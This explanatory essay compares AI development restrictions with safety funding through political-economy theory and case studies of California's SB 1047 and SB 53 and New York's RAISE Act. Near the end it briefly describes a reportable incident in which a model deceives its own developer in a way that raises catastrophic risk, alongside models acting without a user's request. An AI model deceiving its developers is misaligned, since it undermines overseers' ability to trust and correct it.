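# Restricting AI Development or Funding AI Safety: How the Two Fare in Politics

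## Restriction and safety funding as two policy choices

Advanced AI systems may cause serious harm because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Governments and private donors can lower that risk in two main ways, by restricting development or by funding safety work. A restriction is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on building or releasing AI systems, or on the computing centres they need. For example, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Safety funding is public or private money for research, testing and institutions meant to make AI safer, and it does not limit what developers may build. For example, the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which opened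 in 2023, pays researchers to study how to make machine-learning systems safe.

Many measures fall between restriction and safety funding, and it helps to classify them by asking who, if anyone, can keep a finished model off the market. A disclosure law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not forbid a release, so the burden on them is paperwork and perhaps some harm to their reputation. Mandatory testing is close to disclosure if the developer only has to run the test and file the result, but it is a restriction if a failed test blocks the release. Public testing bodies, such as the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023, are closer to funding, because the government pays for the staff and the tests and usually has no power to block a model.

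Restricting AI development and funding safety research can both affect whether safeguards are ready before dangerous capabilities arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this aim differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to improve the order in which they appear. He worried about nanotechnology because a destructive self-replicating machine seemed easier to build than a defence against it, which would leave a period of vulnerability. If a dangerous AI capability is four years away and the safeguards against it are six years away, a rule that delays the capability by two years closes the gap. Funding that brings the safeguards forward by two years also closes it, though it is doubtful that money can speed up some research that much. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*,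 finds an early case of using both approaches among the followers of Mo Zi in Warring States China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and also taught cities how to withstand a siege.

So considering timing alone, restriction and safety funding can substitute for each other. But they differ in who pays, which greatly affects their political acceptability. Political acceptability here means how likely lawmakers are to adopt a measure and keep it, given who can block it.

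### Five firms and 330 million people

The standard account of why small groups beat large ones comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they know they would all gain, because each can leave the work to others and still get the benefit. The problem is worse in larger groups. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson explained that someone who acts alone for a group of ten identical members keeps a tenth of the benefit, while someone who does so for a group of a million keeps a millionth. Large groups overcome the problem through compulsion or what Olson called selective incentives, which are goods that only contributors receive. For example, the association that lobbied for American doctors also provided its members with medical journals and help with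 malpractice suits.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies a total of $100 million and bring the American public benefits worth $1 billion. Split evenly, that is a loss of $20 million for each company and a gain of about $3 for each of 330 million residents. A company that spends $1 million on lobbyists comes out ahead if the spending raises the chance of blocking the rule by more than 5 percentage points. A resident who gives $10 to the campaign for the rule gives up more than they gain, even if that gift alone decides the vote. About 330,000 residents would have to donate their entire expected gain to match one company's $1 million.

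Protection from a catastrophe may well be worth far more than 3 dollars a head, but the free-rider problem would remain even at 3,000 dollars, since the resident would still get the benefit without contributing. However, Olson assumed that members are self-interested, and conceded that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious organisations. Groups that campaign on AI risk with donors' money are much more like those organisations than like a trade association, so the theory probably understates how much organised support a restriction can attract.

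### Why an industry might want rules

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry that can organise will obtain regulation, which is then as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", although Olson's argument suggests that companies naturally oppose regulation. Such an industry most wants control over who may enter the market. Stigler reasoned that firms would prefer this to cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a barrier keeps them out. He saw the same weakness in research money, since the leading universities had found no way to exclude other claimants and would see their share of federal funds shrink. Anyone lobbying for AI safety grants likewise risks having to share them with newcomers.

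Stigler found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran mostly long hauls on which trucks hardly competed with them, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. He also studied occupational licensing, where opponents seemed to matter. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they won licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. Stigler admitted that the licensing results were not robust, and over half the coefficients were not statistically significant. It is still plausible that an organised group that stands to lose from a law can weaken or delay it even when it cannot prevent it.

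Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), put Stigler's argument into equations and reached a milder conclusion. In the model a politician chooses n voters to benefit, out of a total of N, and taxes the rest. The politician's majority is

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

where f is the net probability that a beneficiary gives support and h the net probability that a person who pays puts up opposition. Support rises with the gain per head, but by less and less; opposition rises with the tax per head, and by more and more. The politician therefore stops at the point where a further dollar of transfer would lose as much support as it gained, and that point comes before the winners have taken all they could. It also pays the politician to treat people on the losing side differently, and to spare those who would otherwise make the most trouble. Nobody gets everything. For a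 fight over AI rules this suggests that a weakened bill is a more likely result than either the first draft or a clean defeat, at least where both sides can cost a politician votes.

Much later, Peltzman argued that even safety rules that do good on balance can favour large firms, as the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts. The requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective burdens small innovators more than established companies, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove many smaller banks out of business. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies Olson and Stigler to AI and argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

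The leading AI companies should ask for restriction if a barrier against newcomers is worth more to them than the cost of complying, and fight it otherwise. The theory does not predict which they will do, so the way to find out is to look at who lobbied on each side of actual bills.

### Where the two levers fall in Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the idea that industries capture their regulators was much too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which James DeLong reviewed in *Models of Regulation* (1982), Wilson sorted policies into a grid by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on the grid.

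| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: telecommunications rules | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: sugar subsidies | Majoritarian politics: defence against asteroids |

Restricting AI development is like closing tax loopholes in that a few companies bear the cost and everybody shares the benefit. Such a measure needs an entrepreneur, in Wilson's sense of a politician or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who haven't organised themselves. One exception is a limit on the construction of computing centres. The neighbours of a planned centre are few, know they would be affected, and benefit directly from the limit, so this kind of restriction belongs in the interest group cell and ought to do better.

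Safety funding is harder to classify. If the government spends 100 million dollars of tax money on research, each resident pays about 30 cents, which is too little to lobby over. If 50 laboratories share the money, each gets 2 million dollars, which is enough to lobby for. For the laboratories, this is client politics, the easiest kind to win. But the safety itself benefits everyone, and in that respect the programme resembles asteroid defence, which hardly anyone opposes and no strong group demands.

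The prediction, then, is that restriction will meet organised opposition from a handful of companies, fail more often than safety funding, and pass mostly in versions that cost those companies much less than the first draft. Safety funding is predicted to pass more easily, but in amounts that depend on how hard a small number of recipients can lobby, because few others are asking for it. The prediction about funding is less certain. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* ranks the cells by likely success, with client politics first, interest group politics second, and the other two well behind. If the safety laboratories are too few or too new to count as an organised client, funding loses most of its advantage over restriction. The ranking is also only an illustration, with no data behind it. The chapter does report Paul Burstein's study of a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989 and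 1990, most of which failed. Burstein did not sort the proposals by which sides had organised, so the study cannot test the ranking, but it does show that failure is the usual result. The defeat of an AI bill is therefore little evidence about restriction until it is compared with how bills fare in general.

Two objections to the grid apply with some force to AI. The law professor Peter Schuck, whose point DeLong repeats, asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Forecasts of AI risk differ so widely that people can disagree about which cell a policy belongs in. The second objection, from the teaching chapter, is that politicians arrange the costs and benefits and can rearrange them to win allies. The chapter's version of the grid therefore sorts policies by which sides have organised, so a restriction can move to another cell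 once its supporters build a lobby, even if the bill stays the same.

### When the public is watching

Olson had already noticed a limit to this. Single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but American business as a whole could not stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare laws, because it faced other large organised groups on questions that divided the nation. Pepper Culpepper (2010) gave a more general explanation in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose whom to support, whatever their opinion on it. Companies do best in what Culpepper called quiet politics, where the rules are technical, few reporters follow them, and officials defer to the industry's experts.

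A decade later, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) reviewed new research on the claim and largely upheld it, with additions. Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, both of which drew wide public attention. It won an equally public vote on an inheritance tax by presenting a united front and persuading voters that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Public attention therefore weakens business but doesn't guarantee that it will lose. Culpepper also observed that the technology giants now act alone more than through associations, and that governments can play companies off against each other once they stop acting together, as British ministers did with the large banks after the financial crisis. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, one company that splits from the others could matter a lot.

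Public attention to a disaster also fades quickly, so *Assessing the Lay of the Land* advises opponents of a new rule to play for time and insist on "more study". In AI policy, more study can mean safety funding. Legislators can therefore fund safety research as a polite way to put off restrictions, and a vote for that funding does not always show that a legislator takes the risk seriously.

### Four questions for every case

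Comparing restrictions with safety funding requires questions that apply to both a vetoed bill and a research grant. The first is whether lawmakers or donors adopted the measure. If compromise is the normal result, as in Peltzman's model, one must also ask how much of the original proposal survived. A bill that began as a ban and passed as a reporting requirement counts as adopted, even though it requires only disclosure.

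A policy can also be undone after it passes. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, through the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, then repealed the act after an outcry from the wealthier pensioners who had to pay for it. Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay for Social Security through a visible deduction from their wages, so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could scrap the program. Grants create recipients who will defend them in a somewhat similar way, while most of the people a restriction protects never learn that it protected them.

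The last question is how large the measure was relative to the problem it addressed. For a restriction, that means how many developers and models it covered and how long it could delay a dangerous release. For funding, it means how the sum compares with the cost of the work and with what companies spend on making systems more capable. A grant programme of 10 million dollars can pass without a single vote against it because it is too small for anyone to object to.

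## SB 1047: how California's frontier AI bill passed and was vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, both houses passed it by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill is a useful first case because its central prohibition was still in the text that reached the governor.

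In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits them with many of the bill's specifics. Wiener, who had spent part of 2023 at San Francisco salons where researchers and activists discussed the future of AI, was the bill's entrepreneur in the terms of Wilson's grid.

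### The March draft

The 20 March version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, the bill required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

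A developer who could rule them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, write a safety plan and test the model after training. If an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, the developer could not train or release the model.

The certificates would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, which would also have issued safety guidance and accredited outside auditors. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, or 30 per cent for a later violation, and could have asked a court to order the model's deletion. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

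The bill also proposed public spending on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Its first stated purpose was to study how to deploy large models safely. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that the bill's safety duties forced developers into "speculative fiction", yet it praised CalCompute. That fits the prediction that funding meets less resistance than restriction. But the praise didn't commit anyone to spending, because the final text left CalCompute's funding to a later budget.

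### Who won which amendment

By early June, the bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than $100 million, and legislators had dropped the clause about similar performance. A much larger rewrite followed on 18 June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the changes and the objections behind several of them.

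The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that self-certification required developers to judge a model's capabilities before training it, when there was nothing yet to test. The committee agreed and removed the requirement. But self-certification had also exempted developers from the bill's other duties, so removing it made the bill stricter. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety plan and assess the risks.

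Developers of open-weight models feared the shutdown requirement. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run, copy and change the model, so the original developer cannot shut down other people's copies. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for independent audits. The committee made audits compulsory from 2028 and barred developers from releasing a covered model without an auditor's certificate. It also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a flat prohibition, because "refrain" arguably meant only that the developer should try.

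The August amendments were mostly a response to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but offered support if legislators rebuilt it around deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what it contained, and they would share liability if a poor plan contributed to an actual catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to write them into law. Its own leaders had spent months drafting such a plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

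Legislators then abolished the Frontier Model Division, dropped the penalty of perjury and a uniform-pricing rule, and limited civil penalties on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They softened developers' duty from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". They also set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so that a small company adapting someone else's model would not count as its developer. But they kept the identity checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, both of which Anthropic had asked them to change. In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between its own version and the original.

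The table compares the March draft, the text the privacy committee approved in June, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which went to Newsom.

| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; or fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations | As in June, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
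| **Duty before training** | Certify that the model is safe, or adopt safeguards | Safety plan and shutdown capability | As in June, and publish the plan with redactions |
| **Audits** | As appropriate | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, no certificate needed |
| **State body** | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no Division |
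| **Largest first penalty** | 10% of development cost, without labour | 10% of development cost, without labour | 10% of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |
| **Release despite unreasonable risk** | Developer must "refrain" | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The final SB 1047 was still a restriction rather than a disclosure law. Amendments had removed the regulator with its own staff and most of the state's power to punish a careless developer before anything went wrong, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction. The fines were modest for companies of this size. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the fine for a first violation would have been at most $10 million, plus any damages a court awarded.

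### Trade associations, rival developers and members of Congress

By June, 39 organisations had registered in support of the bill and 19 against it, though these counts are a poor measure of the two sides' relative strength. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups, startups and small investors, but they also included one large union, the Service Employees International Union. The opponents were nearly all trade associations, and several, such as the California Land Title Association, had no obvious stake in AI. Olson's theory helps to explain why they joined. These associations already existed for other purposes and had lobbyists in Sacramento, so joining another coalition took little extra effort.

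Over the summer, AI developers opposed the bill under their own names. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers lengthy letters (Local News Matters, 2024), and OpenAI opposed the bill too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the loudest campaign. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto before the legislature's final votes.

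Opposition from within Wiener's own party may have mattered more to a Democratic governor. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represented San Francisco, publicly opposed the bill. On 19 August, four days after the committee vote that approved Anthropic's changes, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly that the bill still had substantial problems.

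Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought California was the natural place to start. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, backed the bill in its last weeks, and so did SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union.

Stigler's theory suggests that large firms welcome rules that keep newcomers out. SB 1047 directly did the reverse, since its thresholds exempted newcomers and put the cost on the largest developers. Consistent with the theory, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic's position is harder to explain. Its second letter concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have cost it little, while the bill would have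 bound competitors that had no such policy. But Google and OpenAI had such policies too, so this cannot be the whole reason Anthropic differed from them.

### Open weights and small firms

The hardest objection to answer on the merits concerned open-weight models. The final bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a covered model nor its derivatives (copies and modified versions) posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it, as it could if it sold access through its own servers, and a stranger may be able to remove its safeguards with further training.

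The privacy committee's analysts doubted that a developer could answer for such changes. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, showing that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. They read OpenAI's guidance to customers as implying that fine-tuning on some 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that amount, begins to change a model's behaviour. Yet the bill kept the original developer responsible until somebody else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a new model under the bill.

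In an open letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) denied that the bill would effectively ban open releases, and the committee assured open-source developers that no downloaded model would contain a kill switch. That assurance was sound, but it did not settle the question of responsibility. If a future open model could help to build a weapon once someone had retrained it, its developer probably could not have released it lawfully. Supporters could answer that the bill was meant to prevent such a release, and that "reasonable care" was judged against the precautions of a developer's peers and did not require a guarantee. The final definition may have accidentally relieved open developers. Read literally, it leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which looks like a drafting slip, although the developer's safety plan still had to deal with later modifications.

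The objection about small firms was weaker, at least as opponents usually put it. Anjney Midha, an Andreessen Horowitz partner, said in an interview for the firm's website that the bill had blindsided founders. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) cited more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020. Hardly any startup spends $100 million on computing power for a single training run. The committee estimated in June that even the most advanced models used about a tenth of the bill's computation threshold, so the bill would at first have covered no one. Anthropic, which expected to fall under the bill, agreed that smaller companies would largely be exempt.

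The bill could still have hurt startups indirectly. Many build their products on open models from larger companies, and they would have had fewer to choose from if Meta, for example, had stopped publishing its weights. This argument deserved more attention than it got, because it holds however high the cost threshold is. But it depends on how Meta would have reacted, which is unknown because the bill was vetoed.

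Some claims in the campaign against the bill were inaccurate. Wiener complained that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups, were telling people that developers could go to prison for failing to anticipate harm. The bill never made that a crime. It did require certificates under penalty of perjury at the time, so a developer who knowingly lied to the state risked prosecution.

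Opponents also argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. According to LAist, Wiener replied that he doubted Congress and the White House would act together, and that the bill mostly wrote into law the testing that companies had already promised to governments. Anthropic preferred federal rules in principle but feared that Congress would not act in time.

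### What the lobbying filings record

California makes organisations report what they spend on lobbying each quarter, but not what they spend on each bill, so the filings cannot show what the campaign against SB 1047 cost. CalMatters (2024) found that Google reported more than $10.7 million for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly sum from any organisation in a decade. That quarter included the final votes on the bill and the veto.

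But $9.75 million of it went to two associations, which spent nearly all of it on media consulting and advertised against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for everything else, and Google's filing lists more than 30 bills, according to LAist. One of the two associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was also a registered opponent of SB 1047, so some of its work may also have helped oppose that bill. The known spending is still small compared with the roughly $168 million that all groups spent on lobbying in the state that quarter.

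Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, but nothing to Newsom. The legislature had already passed SB 1047, so the gifts may have bought goodwill but could not have changed legislators' votes on the bill. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, which indicates when the company became interested in state bills but not how much it spent on them.

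Claims about influence go well beyond these records, and most come from people who took a side. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of the campaign, wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and had encouraged senior politicians to disparage the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the industry had created an outsized opposition campaign by activating a network of AI companies. Klein attributed the investors' opposition largely to their desire for profit. Hiring a well-connected lobbyist is evidence that the firm tried to influence Newsom, but not that it succeeded.

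### From 32 votes to 1 to a veto

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, before most of the large companies had weighed in. Opposition then grew at almost every stage, even as amendments made the bill easier on developers. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8 to 0, its judiciary committee 9 to 1 and its appropriations committee 11 to 3, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against the bill than in May.

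The concessions therefore did not win over the opposition, although it might have grown further without them. The legislature produced the kind of compromise that Peltzman's model predicts, but a governor can reject the entire compromise. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house (27 senators and 54 members of the Assembly). The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was six short, and the legislature did not override the veto.

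### Testing Newsom's reasons

Newsom's main objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

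The gap Newsom described was real. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing-power threshold but not the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. The privacy committee had conceded that the legislature might have to revise the floor. Still, the gap is a reason to add a second law for smaller models, and an odd reason to have no law for the largest. Lowering the thresholds would also have covered the small firms that most opponents said they wanted to protect.

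Stronger evidence against the argument is that Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law also limited to the largest models, a year after the veto. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a size threshold acceptable when the duties were lighter. Either way, the threshold alone does not explain the veto well.

Many supporters of the bill attribute the veto to lobbying. Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles one that the California Chamber of Commerce made in June, when it said that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The resemblance is weak evidence of lobbying's influence, because many people with no connection to lobbyists held the same view. Newsom also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. If the same companies fought those bills equally hard, lobbying cannot fully explain the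 veto.

Another possible reason for the veto is the state's dependence on technology money. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom work for or invest in technology companies, and Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. Wiener had a good answer to the threat of relocation, since the bill also applied to developers outside California and a company would have gained little by moving. The governor's office may not have believed him.

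Newsom's ambitions are another possible explanation for the veto. Many people expected him to run for president, and a candidate needs donors and the goodwill of party leaders such as Pelosi. But a candidate also needs voters, and the sponsors had polling in which most Californians supported the core of the bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Ambition explains the veto only if Newsom thought few of those voters would remember it, as one would expect from Culpepper's account of low-salience politics.

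Better evidence could partly separate these explanations. If Newsom's stated reason was decisive, there should be drafts or emails from the session in which his staff asked Wiener to cover smaller models or to base the rules on how models are used. Calendars and correspondence would show whether company lobbyists reached him before he decided, and a comparison of all the technology bills on his desk that autumn would show whether he vetoed more of those that the big developers opposed. If revenue worried him, state finance officials probably wrote him an estimate of what the bill might cost. Ambition is the hardest to document, though donations to his committees around the time of the veto would be a start. Even with these records, lobbying and revenue would be difficult to separate, because warning a governor about lost revenue is a large part of an industry lobbyist's job.

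## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: the disclosure laws that passed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to work out what a better law would contain. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts took no position on any particular bill, but they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, that government collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

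*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the law that followed took its approach from this report. A state that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits, the harm may come first. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that lawmakers can use later.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Wiener had begun 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. He added safety plans and incident reports in July, after the experts had finished. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, returned for SB 53, and the Secure AI Project joined them, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

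The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time a new model comes out.

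Each company sets the standard in its own plan. A plan with a very high threshold for what counts as dangerous would be lawful if the company published it and followed it. The company can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This approach is close to what Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, but without the liability for catastrophes.

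The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to it. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

Earlier California proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch", but the final law has neither, as the law firm Steptoe noted. The experts had wanted outside checks, so the law took up their advice on transparency more fully than their advice on verification. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protections now cover only employees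 whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

CalCompute survived, but as a committee that would plan the cluster, and even the committee exists only if a later budget pays for it.

The state Senate approved the final bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. It had approved the final version of SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, by 30 to 9. So senators were about as willing to pass that ban as a disclosure law, and the concessions mattered mainly for getting the governor's signature.

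### How New York replaced its release ban

New York's legislature passed its own ban, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before SB 53 became law. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the act, which borrowed heavily from SB 1047. A state Senate draft from early June 2025 required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The next draft, dated 9 June, dropped both provisions, and both houses passed it three days later, according to PolicyRisk's timeline.

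The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

After a bill passes in New York, the governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor instead of simply signing or vetoing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* calls these changes "chapter amendments". Governor Kathy Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act was SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After an initial stalemate, she signed the bill as passed on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators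 would rewrite it. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported in late March that she had signed the rewrite.

The new text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old one. It has no release ban, and its fines are a tenth as large. It measures a developer's size by revenue instead of spending on computing power, which exempts well-funded startups with few sales. In the table, "RAISE as signed" means this new text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

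| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | As in SB 53, with academic research exempt |
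| **Duties before release** | Safety plan, safeguards and shutdown capability, starting before training | Published safety plan and summary of risk assessments | Published safety plan, test records and "appropriate safeguards" | As in SB 53, in more detail, plus registration |
| **Power to stop a release** | Ban on unreasonable risk; court injunctions | None | Ban on unreasonable risk; court injunctions | None on safety grounds |
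| **Audits** | Yearly, by outsiders, from 2026 | None | None | None |
| **Incident reporting** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, broad definition | 72 hours, SB 53's narrow definition; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| **Liability** | Attorney general can sue over unsafe conduct | Attorney general can sue over missing documents or reports, false statements and broken plans | Attorney general can sue over any breach, including unsafe release | As in SB 53 |
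| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of computing cost for a first violation, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

City & State counted the 72-hour deadline as a significant win for the legislators, but it will rarely apply because the rewrite narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the bill as originally passed, a developer had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The rewrite uses California's list of four kinds of incident. Three of them require death, injury or a billion dollars of damage, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

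A new office in the Department of Financial Services is a more substantial gain. It charges large developers for its running costs and can require further disclosures by rule. Large developers must register with it before operating a frontier model in New York. Registration is formally a condition on development, but the office cannot refuse a company because its model is dangerous, and failing to register costs $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, while lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) thought it went no further in substance than SB 53. The lawyers are closer to the truth about developers' present duties, though the office's rules could add to those duties.

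### What the companies asked for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the Assembly's amendments. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that the bill would require what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. This fits Stigler's account of why firms welcome regulation. Anthropic had been less supportive of RAISE. In June, when that bill still contained the release ban, the company's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad.

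OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor campaigned against it as it had against SB 1047. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat companies that had already accepted federal or European requirements as meeting the state's. The final law partly allows this, because it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

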